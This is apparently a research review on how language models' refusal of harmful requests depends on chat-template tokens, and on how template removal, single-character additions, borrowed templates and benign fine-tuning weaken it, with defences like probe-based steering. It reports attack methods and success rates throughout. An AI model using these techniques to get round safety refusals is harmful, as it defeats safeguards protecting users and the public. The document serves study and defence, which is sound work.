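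Since these models are from families with little or no cliff, a jump toward refusal fits what Yin and colleagues found in safer models. A jump is also expected because refusal writing measures support for words like "sorry" as the next token, and a model is unlikely to produce these in the middle of its reasoning, even if it is certain to refuse later. The prediction therefore holds in both studies, but part of the change would occur in any model that states its decision in the first words of its answer.

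### Is the outcome already settled before the thinking?

The start of the thinking is a better place to test this, because the next word there usually doesn't reveal whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) examined the probabilities of words like "Okay" and "Sorry" at this point across layers. In the deep layers, words like "Okay" rose toward the top of the ranking and refusal words fell, whether or not the model later refused. The study treats the affirmative opening as part of how these models start to reason.

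Ri and colleagues found that the final-layer activation at the first thinking token still predicts whether the final answer will be a refusal. They trained probes on this activation in four open models (Qwen3 8B, Olmo-3 7B Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B), and the probes scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Probes that saw only the first word scored 0.50 to 0.60 when harmful and harmless prompts were combined. The refusal signal in these models is therefore strong right after the template even though the first word barely predicts the outcome, whereas in an ordinary chat model a strong signal at the end of the template is hard to separate from the first word of the refusal.

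The thinking also had a limited effect on the outcome. Ri and colleagues kept the first 20% of a chain of thought and had the model write several answers from there. Disagreement among the answers was already below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 1 (an even split). Turning thinking on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. When the text of the thinking appeared to waver, the outcome was usually already fixed.

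Yamaguchi and colleagues instead emphasize that the chain of thought does influence refusal. They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each chain, then scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table compares how much the scores varied across all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers from the same chain of thought.

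| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction would occur even if the thinking had no effect. If one answer out of 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the overall standard deviation is 0.196, but the average standard deviation within the five groups is 0.08. However, for some prompts the model refuses in every answer that follows one chain of thought and complies in every answer that follows another, which would almost never happen by chance.

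The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The low numbers in the first column, especially for GPT-OSS-20B, show that most prompts lead to nearly the same outcome every time, so the thinking matters mainly for borderline prompts. Even for those, the outcome can be settled early in the thinking. In the distilled Llama model, which learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome of borderline prompts was settled more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size.

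Yin and colleagues included the same distilled Llama model in their study of the cliff. If the model's opening sentence often determines that it will comply, the high refusal score later in its thinking is unlikely to reflect an intention to refuse. The probe may instead be detecting the request's harmfulness, which Weng and colleagues could read throughout the thinking of other models. The score at the closing tokens would then reflect a decision to comply that the model made much earlier. But the two studies used different prompts, and the early decisions appeared only in a borderline subset. Running the probe on the chains of thought whose opening sentences determined the outcome would test this explanation.

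## What happens to refusal when the template is removed or changed?

Most open chat models refuse harmful requests less often when part or all of the template is missing, though they usually still refuse the majority. This may be because the model loses the refusal signal at the post-instruction tokens, because the input looks unfamiliar, or because the model treats the request as unfinished text and continues it. Existing studies only partly separate these explanations.

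### Leaving out only the post-instruction tokens

In the cleanest test, Zhao and colleagues gave three models harmful requests from AdvBench, once in the full template and once in a template that stopped at the end of the user's message. Everything before the message stayed the same.

| Model | Refused with the tokens | Refused without them | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 14.7 |
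| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 37.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 16.7 |

Removing the template tokens cut Llama 3's refusals by more than a third, even though these tokens are identical for every request. This suggests that the template does more than pass along a decision the model has already made.

Still, all three models refused most of the requests without the post-instruction tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they have processed these tokens, but this can't be generally true if Llama 2 refuses 85% of harmful requests without them. The activation at the last token of the message already reflects harmfulness, and that often seems to be enough for a refusal.

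The scoring makes both numbers harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, so any other output counts as a failure to refuse. If a model just adds another sentence to the user's message, it hasn't complied with the request, but this lowers the refusal rate as much as a harmful answer would. The search could also overcount refusals without the template, because a model could write the missing template tokens itself and then refuse.

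### Removing more of the template in newer models

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested three small models with different parts of the template missing. The paper is mainly about distillation, but it also reports results for the original models. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that these original models complied with, according to a judge model.

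| Model | Full template | No sequence or turn markers | No role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Llama complied almost three times as often when it received the request alone, while Gemma's compliance barely changed. Small differences in Gemma's row probably mean little, because it complied with 14.5% of requests in one test without control tokens and 17.8% of the same requests in another. On SORRY-Bench, removing the template raised compliance from 27% to 35% in Llama, from 16% to 20% in Gemma and from 36% to 45% in Qwen.

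The odd result is Qwen's on HarmBench, where it complied with nearly half of the requests when only the role markers were missing, but with a third when the whole template was gone. If the only problem were having fewer tokens to hold a refusal signal, removing all of them should increase compliance at least as much as removing some. A partial template may disrupt Qwen's refusals more than no template does. Or Qwen, given only the request, may sometimes continue it as text, which a judge looking for harmful content wouldn't count as compliance.

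These removals affect tokens on both sides of the message, so they can't show how much of the change comes from the post-instruction tokens.

### Safety training and dependence on the template

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models before and after extra safety training. They removed the role tokens and a system prompt that describes how to lay out the reasoning and the answer. That prompt doesn't mention safety, so removing it didn't take away an instruction to refuse.

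Their test requests came from three sets, which included jailbreaks and harmful requests from real users. Llama Guard classified each of the model's responses as safe or unsafe. Each table cell shows the average share of safe responses with the template, then without it.

| Model | Before extra safety training | After fine-tuning on safe replies | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46% → 45% | 90% → 77% | 99.9% → 93% |
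| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61% → 62% | 95% → 88% | 99.5% → 88% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 71% → 57% | 95% → 79% | 99.6% → 86% |

Before safety training, the template made almost no difference to the two distilled models. Training made them much safer, but their safety scores fell by 7 to 13 points when the template was missing. Liu and colleagues call this a formatting shortcut, meaning that the model learns to treat the template as a cue for refusing.

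The table supports a weaker claim, that most of the gain in safety carried over to requests without the template and only the remainder depended on the format. In the 7B model, fine-tuning raised the safe share by 44 points with the template and by 32 points without it. Reinforcement learning raised it by 53 points with the template and by 48 without it.

The training method affects how much refusal depends on the format. When Liu and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm on the same 7B model, the gap was 17.4 points instead of 6.5. They also found that the gap widened over roughly the first 40 training steps and then narrowed, while refusal of harmless requests kept rising. They think the model first relied on the template and later on alarming words.

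Judge errors could account for some of the gap. Liu and colleagues had human experts check 150 of Llama Guard's decisions for the original model and 150 for a model trained with their own method. Llama Guard rated 54% of the original model's replies safe, while the experts rated 65% safe. For the trained model, both rated 99.3% safe. Llama Guard seems to label too many replies unsafe when a model often complies, so it may exaggerate the loss of safety when a missing template makes a model comply more often.

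### Borrowed templates

A model can also receive a complete template from another model family. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both this and missing templates, using all 520 AdvBench requests. Their eight models, which included Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

When Jiang and colleagues left out every control token, the probability of a chosen harmful reply rose by a factor of about 10 billion, averaged over 50 requests. Even after such an increase, a reply can remain very unlikely, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and can be extremely small. A passage that starts at 1 in 10²⁰, for example, would rise only to 1 in 10 billion.

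The result with a borrowed template is more informative. Llama 3 complied with only 1.3% of the requests with a template from another model family. The same model failed to refuse 41% of requests in Zhao and colleagues' test, where the post-instruction tokens were missing. Both studies used AdvBench and searched for refusal phrases, so the comparison is reasonable, although their phrase lists may differ.

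The borrowed format replaced the markers Llama 3 was trained on, but it still showed where the message ended and whose turn came next. Llama 3 therefore seems to need some marker of the end of the user's turn to refuse, but not its own tokens. This fits the idea that models gather information at boundaries in general. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since Jiang and colleagues report low compliance under borrowed templates for only some of the open models.

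### One extra character after the template

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, kept the template complete and added one character at the end. They tested 14 open models on 100 AdvBench requests and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. The table gives the share of replies counted as harmful for some of the models.

| Model | Normal template | One character added |
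|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 13B | 12% | 93% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 0% | 0% |

Like an adversarial suffix, the added character can't change the activations at earlier tokens, so any refusal signal at Vicuna's template tokens was still there when it complied with every request. But the reply now started from the added character. For the model to refuse, the signal at the template tokens must also affect what the model predicts at the token from which the reply starts.

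Lin and colleagues explain the failure by noting that when the character appears as a separate token in ordinary text, the next token is most often a number. The model may therefore start a numbered list instead of a refusal, and it tends to continue a list of steps once it has started one. In Guanaco 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, between 82% and 98% of replies began with a number after the change, and none did before.

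This explanation is incomplete. Llama 7B and ChatGLM 6B didn't begin their replies with numbers, yet the share of their replies that were harmful rose to 92% and 62%. Llama 2 splits text into tokens the same way as Vicuna but was not affected. In both Llama 2 and Llama 3, the most likely first words barely changed when Lin and colleagues added the character. Something in these models' training must make their first word less sensitive to the last token, but the experiment doesn't identify what it is.

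The harmful shares are also approximate. When Lin and colleagues read 80 replies themselves, they agreed with the phrase search on 74. Other characters they tried more often produced gibberish, which the search counts as harmful.

### Why does refusal weaken?

The three explanations lead to different predictions, which the table sets out for a model that has lost its post-instruction tokens.

| Explanation | Replies to harmless requests | Replies to harmful requests it no longer refuses | Effect of an unfamiliar substitute template |
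|---|---|---|---|
| Lost refusal signal | Normal answers | Direct, competent answers | Refusal recovers if the new tokens can hold the signal |
| Unfamiliar input | Worse answers | Confused or poor answers | Refusal stays weak |
| Text continuation | Often no answer | More of the user's own message | Refusal recovers because the message has clearly ended |

When the template is removed, a model can continue the user's text instead of replying to it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a safety-trained reasoning model received a request for fake reviews, some praising the user's phone repair shop and some attacking a rival. The model refused when the template was present. Without the template, its reasoning began mid-thought in the voice of the shop owner, worrying about spam filters and about bringing customers to "my store". The model then wrote advice on how to produce the reviews.

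In that example, the model both continued the text and complied with the request. It wrote from the user's point of view and toward the user's goal. One example can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a missing template can weaken refusal by making it unclear who is speaking.

Unfamiliar input doesn't explain Llama 3's behavior well, because the model refused almost everything in a borrowed format. It better explains the behavior of Qwen2.5 3B, which did worst with an incomplete template.

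The best evidence for a lost signal is Leong and colleagues' TempPatch experiment, which weakened refusal. The experiment left the format unchanged, so unfamiliar text or an unfinished message can't explain the result, although a general disturbance might. It shows that losing the signal can weaken refusal, but not that this is the main effect of removing the tokens.

A better experiment would test harmful and harmless requests in three formats: the full template, the template without its post-instruction tokens, and the template with those tokens replaced by the same number of unfamiliar ones. Researchers would sort the outputs into refusals, answers, continuations of the message and nonsense. They could then calculate the refusal rate among actual replies only, and check whether changing the template made the answers to harmless requests worse.

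None of these studies used all of these controls. Zhao and colleagues removed the right tokens but scored refusals by matching phrases. Jiang and colleagues' substitute template also changed the tokens before the message. Budathoki and colleagues measured the models' usefulness only in the normal chat format, and Liu and colleagues didn't report reasoning scores separately with and without the template.

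For Llama 3, the results so far fit the lost-signal and text-continuation explanations better than the unfamiliar-input one. Choosing between the first two would mostly require reading the outputs that Zhao and colleagues classified, by phrase search, as failures to refuse.

### Who runs a model with the wrong template?

Users of hosted chatbots rarely meet this problem, because the provider adds the template on its own servers and users can write only inside the message. Some providers have let developers write the first words of the model's reply, which come right after the template. Lin and colleagues used this access to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The character that worked best on open models didn't raise the harmful share in either model. Other single characters raised it from 0% to as much as 33% in Claude and from 19% to as much as 58% in GPT-3.5. Both models are long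 out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current services.

People who download a model's weights and run it themselves are more exposed, since their own software has to apply the template. That software may send the message as plain text or use another model's format. Lin and colleagues noticed the effect because of an error in another experiment.

Poor documentation makes such errors more likely. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lin and colleagues found that the developers of only four of eight open models had described the training template in a paper, and that only five of the models came with a template file. They also pointed out that someone could tamper with a template in a shared software library, affecting everyone who relied on it.

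Template files are now more common, but they don't always work. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers replacements for the official Qwen templates, including those for Qwen 3.8. According to its description, the official files cause failures in local software, and some users should overwrite the template on their own machine. People who run the same weights may therefore be using different templates, though this doesn't mean that the replacements weaken refusal.

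The main risk of a missing template is to people who expect the model to refuse, such as a company that builds an open model into a product and formats the prompts incorrectly. The company may not notice the mistake if harmless requests still get reasonable answers. Omitting the template is less useful to someone who wants a model that never refuses, because anyone with the weights can change them or ablate the refusal direction, and either method removes far more refusals.

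Safety tests can go wrong in the same way, because the prompt format can change which open model looks safer even when the weights and requests stay the same. On HarmBench, Llama 3.2 3B complies with fewer requests than Qwen2.5 3B when both have their templates (12% against 18%), but with slightly more when both receive the request alone (36% against 32%).

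## Why does fine-tuning weaken refusal, and what does it leave intact?

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, for example to make it better at mathematics or medicine. Afterwards the model may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even if the data contained nothing harmful. In experiments that tested for it, signs that the model recognizes harm largely remained, so fine-tuning seems to weaken the step from recognition to refusal. It is much less certain that this weakening happens at the template tokens.

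Fine-tuning can make a model much less safe. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models for ten passes through 6,659 examples of step-by-step reasoning and 10,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. They then tested the models on two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2 7B, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 8B, and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2 7B.

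These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, but a judge model's scores showed the same trend. Most of the loss of refusal was on jailbreaks. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, the harmfulness of Llama 2's replies rose from 1.0 to 2.0 on plain requests from AdvBench and from 1.0 to 4.3 on one set of jailbreaks. Adding 100 harmful examples to the training data raised Llama 2's attack success rate only a little further, from 61% to 67%.

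### The anchoring explanation

Template anchoring may explain why fine-tuning weakens refusal. On this account, the model recognizes that a request is harmful, and the activations at the post-instruction tokens then determine whether the reply opens with a refusal. Fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing how the model gets from those activations to its first words. The recognition of harm stays mostly intact because it forms earlier.

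If training can easily install a refusal at the end of the template, fine-tuning can easily undo it there. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems, where no answer begins with "I cannot", makes helpful openings more likely after the template, whatever the message. If alignment is shallow, a small change to the first words of the reply could be enough to lose the refusal.

A made-up formula helps to separate two versions of the damage. Suppose that s is the strength of the refusal signal at the template tokens, and that the model refuses when this number is above zero:

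log-odds of refusing = 2s − 5

A harmful request with s = 4 scores 3, so the model refuses it. A harmless request with s = 1 scores −3, so the model answers it. Fine-tuning could change the formula from 2s − 5 to 2s − 9. The harmful request would then score −1 and get an answer, although its signal is as strong as before. Fine-tuning could also leave the formula alone and lower the signal to s = 2, which gives the same score of −1. The model would answer the harmful request in both cases, but only a change in the formula fits the anchoring explanation as stated.

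### Does the model still recognize harm?

Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with answers. They got the answers by steering the models against the refusal direction. After fine-tuning, the models began to comply with harmful requests that weren't in the training data. But the harmfulness score of those requests at t_inst, the last token of the user's message, hardly changed, even with more training examples.

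This is the most direct evidence that recognition survives, but the fine-tuning was mild. The models generated the training answers themselves, so training had to change little besides whether they refused. Training on thousands of examples from another source might change more. The score is also an average over all layers, which could hide changes in some of them.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether fine-tuned models still recognize harm at the template tokens. Their method inserts the assistant header into the middle of a reply and applies a linear probe to one of the header's tokens. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B on either Alpaca or harmful answers, then gave the models the first 100 tokens of harmful replies. After 1,000 training steps on Alpaca, the probe still flagged more than 99% of these replies. After training on harmful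 answers, it flagged about 90% in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2.

These results show that the models still represent harm in a form that a simple probe can read. But the probed activations came after 100 tokens of harmful text as well as the request, so the results don't establish that the models recognize a harmful request when they have to refuse it. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, activations at a header placed right after the prompt separated harmful from harmless conversations much less clearly than activations at a header placed later in the reply.

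The probe also did worse on some jailbreaks after fine-tuning. In Gemma 2, AutoDAN, an attack that automatically writes natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, got past the probe in 2% of cases before fine-tuning, 50% after 500 steps on Alpaca's harmless data, and 20% after 500 steps on harmful answers. It is odd that the harmless data weakened the probe more, but the scoring may partly explain it. An attack counts as successful whenever no check flags the reply, and the checks come every 25 tokens, so a short or harmless reply could also count as a success. In Llama 2, AutoDAN never succeeded in more than 4% of cases after training on Alpaca.

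### Can the template tokens still produce a refusal?

Zhao and colleagues also computed a difference in means at t_post-inst, the last template token, in their fine-tuned models. They compared harmful requests that the models now answered with harmless ones. The models complied with both sets, so the difference couldn't come from an upcoming refusal. Yet adding it to other harmless requests still caused high rates of refusal. The effect was only slightly weaker in models fine-tuned on more examples.

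This result counts against a strong version of the anchoring explanation, in which fine-tuning erases the connection between the template tokens and refusal. If that connection were gone, adding the direction would have no effect. The result is compatible with a weaker version, in which the connection remains but the model needs a stronger signal to refuse.

The steering may also have a stronger effect than a real harmful request. Adding the average difference to a harmless request should move its activation to about where harmful requests lie, and the fine-tuned model answers those. In the made-up example, the harmless request would move from s = 1 to s = 4, which scores −1 under the new formula. If the model refuses anyway, it is probably because steering changes many tokens at once. The experiment therefore shows that the model can still refuse, but not that a harmful request still provides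 enough signal to make it do so.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may mostly affect the surface style of responses. Their result also qualifies their distinction between the two tokens. At t_post-inst, harmful requests still differ from harmless ones along a direction that causes refusal, even when the model answers both. So that token must carry either some information about harm or a refusal signal too weak to take effect.

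A second piece of evidence comes from another version of Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' method, in which the model continues from the inserted header and no probe is used. This version kept triggering refusals during fine-tuning on Alpaca, so training on harmless answers hadn't overwritten the model's tendency to refuse after a header. However, the fine-tuning was mild. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a twentieth of Du and colleagues'. The model's input also included the harmful text it was asked to continue, which may be a stronger signal than a request alone.

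A repair experiment suggests that the original refusal direction can still work after fine-tuning on specialist data. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) built the original model's direction into one layer of a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on medical data. The success score for optimized suffixes fell from 31 to 4. This doesn't show why fine-tuning weakened refusal, because strengthening refusal could protect a model whatever the cause. According to the study, fine-tuning can also shift the layer and token position where the selection procedure finds the direction.

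### Does a harmful request still activate the signal?

The other possibility in the made-up example was a weaker signal. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B while fine-tuning it on just ten synthetic harmful examples. They represented refusal by a small set of k directions, which form the columns of a matrix B₀. For a harmful request with activation h, they measured

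strength = ‖B₀ᵀh‖

This is the length of the part of h that lies along the original refusal directions. They also extracted a new set of directions, Bₜ, during training and measured how far it had moved:

drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖* / k

The norm marked with an asterisk measures the total alignment between the two sets of directions. If each set has only one direction, drift is one minus the absolute cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 gives a drift of 0.2.

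As training went on, harmful requests activated the original refusal directions less, the directions themselves moved, and the attack success rate rose. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri measured how strongly harmful requests activate the original directions, while Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when researchers add a refusal direction. The two results are compatible because a model can respond less to a harmful request and still refuse when someone supplies the missing signal. But the drop in activation suggests that the signal itself weakens, not just the step from the signal to the first words.

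Asif and Mohammadi Amiri argue that general forgetting can't fully explain the loss of refusal, because training acts directly on the refusal directions. Their evidence is limited. The training examples were harmful, so the model was being trained to stop refusing, and any successful training would probably have affected these directions. Their main analysis doesn't compare the refusal directions with random ones, which might have moved just as far. Their definitions also specify a layer but no token, so the result can't show that the change is concentrated in the chat template.

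Du and colleagues found similar movement when fine-tuning on harmless data. At several points during training, they extracted the refusal direction again at the last token of the prompt and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most during the first pass through the data. The drift grew with depth in the two Llama models. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the late ones.

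Some of this movement may come from how the direction is measured. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), a study of safety training, also tried updating the direction during training. The updated direction was very unstable and often failed basic tests of whether it could add and remove refusal, so the researchers used a fixed one instead. If the direction looks different after fine-tuning, then, refusal may have moved, or the difference in means may have become a worse way to find it.

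### What happens when training holds the direction in place?

Du and colleagues tested whether the drift contributes to the loss of safety by adding a penalty to the training objective. For each token of a training answer, they recorded how far the original model's activation extended along the refusal direction r. They then penalized changes in this value:

loss = ordinary training loss + α × total change in r · x

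Here x is the activation at an answer token, and the total is over all answer tokens and layers. They tried either a mild penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) or a strong penalty at the start (α of 1 or 2) followed by ordinary training. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty at the start |
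|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

The penalty reduced both the drift and the attack success rate, and the models still learned the task. Llama 2 solved 66.0% of the reasoning problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.4% with the strong early penalty. This makes it unlikely that the models stayed safer only because they had learned less.

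The results support a causal role for the refusal direction, but they leave much of the damage unexplained. In Llama 3, the mild penalty removed less than 9 points of a 66-point rise. A penalty along a random direction would be a useful control, since limiting any large change might protect refusal somewhat. SWAT, a method that shifts more of the early learning to parts of the network that matter less for safety, had an attack success rate of 31.4% in Llama 3, somewhat better than the strong early penalty.

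Du and colleagues applied the penalty to tokens of the answer, not to the template, which matters for the anchoring explanation. The same weights process every token, so a penalty on the answer also limits changes elsewhere, and the direction at the last prompt token did become more stable. But the experiment can't show that refusal survived because the template tokens were protected.

RefusalGuard uses a related penalty, but it covers several refusal directions instead of one and applies to small learned edits of the activations while the original weights stay fixed. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report attack success rates comparable to those of the original models.

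SPPFT, an earlier method that Du and colleagues included for comparison, identifies the layers most important for safety and freezes those whole layers during fine-tuning. In Llama 2, it lowered the attack success rate from 61.2% to 47.4% after training on harmless data, but it also reduced task accuracy from 66.0% to 59.6%. When the training data included 100 harmful examples, SPPFT had a higher attack success rate than ordinary fine-tuning (76.2% against 67.1%). Freezing a layer fixes its weights, but fine-tuning can still change the earlier layers that produce its input and the later layers that use its output.

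### Does the damage depend on the template?

If fine-tuning mostly changes what the model does after a particular template, using a different template at test time should restore some of the lost refusals. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide the most relevant evidence in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once with each of five templates, then tested each resulting model with all five.

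Two of the five templates were plain text without Llama 2's chat markers, and one of these used the wording of the Alpaca dataset. The other three had the chat markers. One had only the markers, one added the Alpaca wording, and one added Meta's safety prompt before the message. The table shows how often each model gave a highly harmful answer to the 400 direct harmful requests in DirectHarm4. Bold marks cases where the training and test templates matched.

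| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with chat markers | Tested with Alpaca wording in chat markers | Tested with safety prompt and chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain text | 7.8% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Alpaca text | 4.9% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Chat markers | **11.0%** | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording in chat markers | 8.1% | **46.4%** | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt and chat markers | 6.8% | 18.9% | **18.1%** |

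In every comparison, the model was least safe when the test template matched the training template. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is deployed. Compared with using the safety prompt both times, this approach reduced the share of highly harmful answers from 18.1% to 1.1% and the share of mathematics problems solved from 33.5% to 30.0%.

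The damage partly depends on the format, which fits the anchoring explanation, but the largest contrast doesn't involve different post-instruction tokens. Meta's safety prompt comes before the user's message, so the closing tag after the message is the same with and without it. The activations at that tag can still differ, because attention carries information from the safety prompt. A simpler explanation is that a model trained with the safety prompt before thousands of ordinary mathematics problems may learn to ignore it.

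The first column is a better test because the two plain-text templates left out the chat markers. Under the chat template, the share of highly harmful answers was 2.8% before fine-tuning. It rose to 7.8% and 4.9% after training with the plain-text templates, and to 11.0% after training with the chat markers. Training without the closing tag therefore produced roughly a quarter to three fifths of the rise seen with the chat markers. The template seems to account for part of the damage, while the rest carries over between formats.

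The pattern also has exceptions. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K and tested it with the basic chat template, it gave highly harmful answers less often after training with that template (22.8%) than with either of the others (30.5% and 36.3%). When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, and tested it with the Alpaca wording, the rates were similar for all three training templates (42.5% to 45.8%). With ChatDoctor, a medical dataset, the differences were only a few percentage points.

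How much fine-tuning weakens refusal also depends on the content of the request. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for a harmful social media post. With the basic chat template, Llama 2's rate of highly harmful answers to these requests rose from 4% to 22% after training on GSM8K. Adding 2,483 examples of safe responses to harmful requests to the training data cut the rate on DirectHarm4 from 11.0% to 0.3%, but only from 22% to 14% on the requests that begin like mathematics problems. A uniform shift toward helpful openings after the template wouldn't by itself explain this difference.

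Lyu and colleagues suggest that models can carry what they learned in one template over to another while still following the safety instructions in the new one, but they say their understanding of why this works "remains quite limited". They don't attribute their results to the template tokens.

### What else could explain the damage?

The studies have measured the loss of refusal, changes in the refusal direction and, under some conditions, the survival of information about harm. The central claim of the anchoring explanation is still an inference: that fine-tuning breaks refusal by changing how the model gets from the template tokens to its first words. Testing it would require comparing the probabilities of refusal words at the last template token before and after fine-tuning, for requests whose internal signals stayed the same.

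General drift in the weights is one rival explanation. Neural networks often lose older abilities when they learn new tasks, and Lyu and colleagues mention this "catastrophic forgetting" as a possible cause. It would explain why the damage carries over between templates and why freezing a few layers gives incomplete protection. But indiscriminate forgetting should weaken the harmfulness reading along with refusal, and in the test by Zhao and colleagues the reading didn't fade. More selective forgetting could still be responsible, because refusal may depend on a more fragile mechanism than recognition does.

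The model may also learn a broad habit of answering that affects the whole reply, not just its first words. This is consistent with the success of a penalty on the answer tokens. Alternatively, training may move the refusal directions at every token, and researchers may see the change at the template tokens only because they usually measure there.

An experiment with LoRA could help separate these explanations. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which researchers can switch on or off. They could process the user's message with the add-on and the template tokens without it, then do the reverse. If the damage arises while the model processes the template tokens, switching off the add-on only for those tokens should restore refusal. If refusal returns only when the add-on is off for the user's message, the damage starts earlier.

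Zhang, Estornell and colleagues did something close to this by switching the add-on off only while their probe read the inserted header. This made almost no difference with the harmful openings, but the probe was already working so well there that there was little to restore. The results on jailbreaks were mixed. In Gemma 2 after 500 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, switching the add-on off lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 50% to 38% but raised the success rate of optimized suffixes from 18% to 36%. The test also measured only what the probe could detect, not whether the model would refuse.

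## Can the signal at these tokens be used to make refusal sturdier?

Several defences that use a model's own harm and refusal signals stop most known jailbreaks, often with little extra computation. However, some also block many harmless requests, and their developers mostly tested them on attacks not designed to beat them.

Any-Depth Alignment uses the model's reliance on the template tokens by inserting the assistant header again during the reply. Other defences try to make refusal depend less on these tokens. Deep alignment, for example, trains the model to refuse partway through an answer. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a module that makes an explicit safe-or-unsafe decision.

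| Defence | Where it reads the signal | What it does | Role of the template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and steer | Every token of the reply | Pushes the model toward refusal | Supply the direction, but not the reading |
| Latent Guard | Last token of the user's message | Flags the request | None |
| Any-Depth Alignment | Assistant header inserted in the reply | Stops the reply | Essential |
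| Deep alignment | No separate reading | Trains the model to refuse mid-reply | Meant to matter less |
| Safe Transformer | Added module halfway through the network | Switches between helping and refusing | One of two places to read the decision |

### Carrying the template's signal into the reply

If attacks succeed by disturbing the template tokens, a check on the reply might still catch them. Leong and colleagues first tested whether their probes from the template positions also work on replies. They collected harmful replies from successful jailbreaks and ordinary replies to harmless requests, then applied the probes to the first 50 tokens of each. In Llama 3 8B, probes from the middle layers distinguished the two kinds of reply fairly accurately across all 50 positions.

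Their defence uses one of these probe directions, d, at every token of the reply. It changes the activation x in one layer if the reading is above a threshold λ:

x′ = x + αd, if x · d > λ

x′ = x, otherwise

The threshold λ is halfway between the average readings on harmful and harmless replies. If those averages are 10 and 2, λ is 6, so only tokens with readings above 6 get the push. The strength α was 1 in Llama 3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 2 9B. In both models, the most accurate probe came from the last template token.

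Since d is a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at that token, it closely resembles the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Adding such a direction was already known to cause refusals. The new part is adding it only when the model's reply looks harmful.

| Attack | Gemma 2 9B, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
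| Generated suffixes | 62.3% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 3.1% |
| Repeated rewriting | 94.3% → 11.9% | 56.6% → 16.2% |

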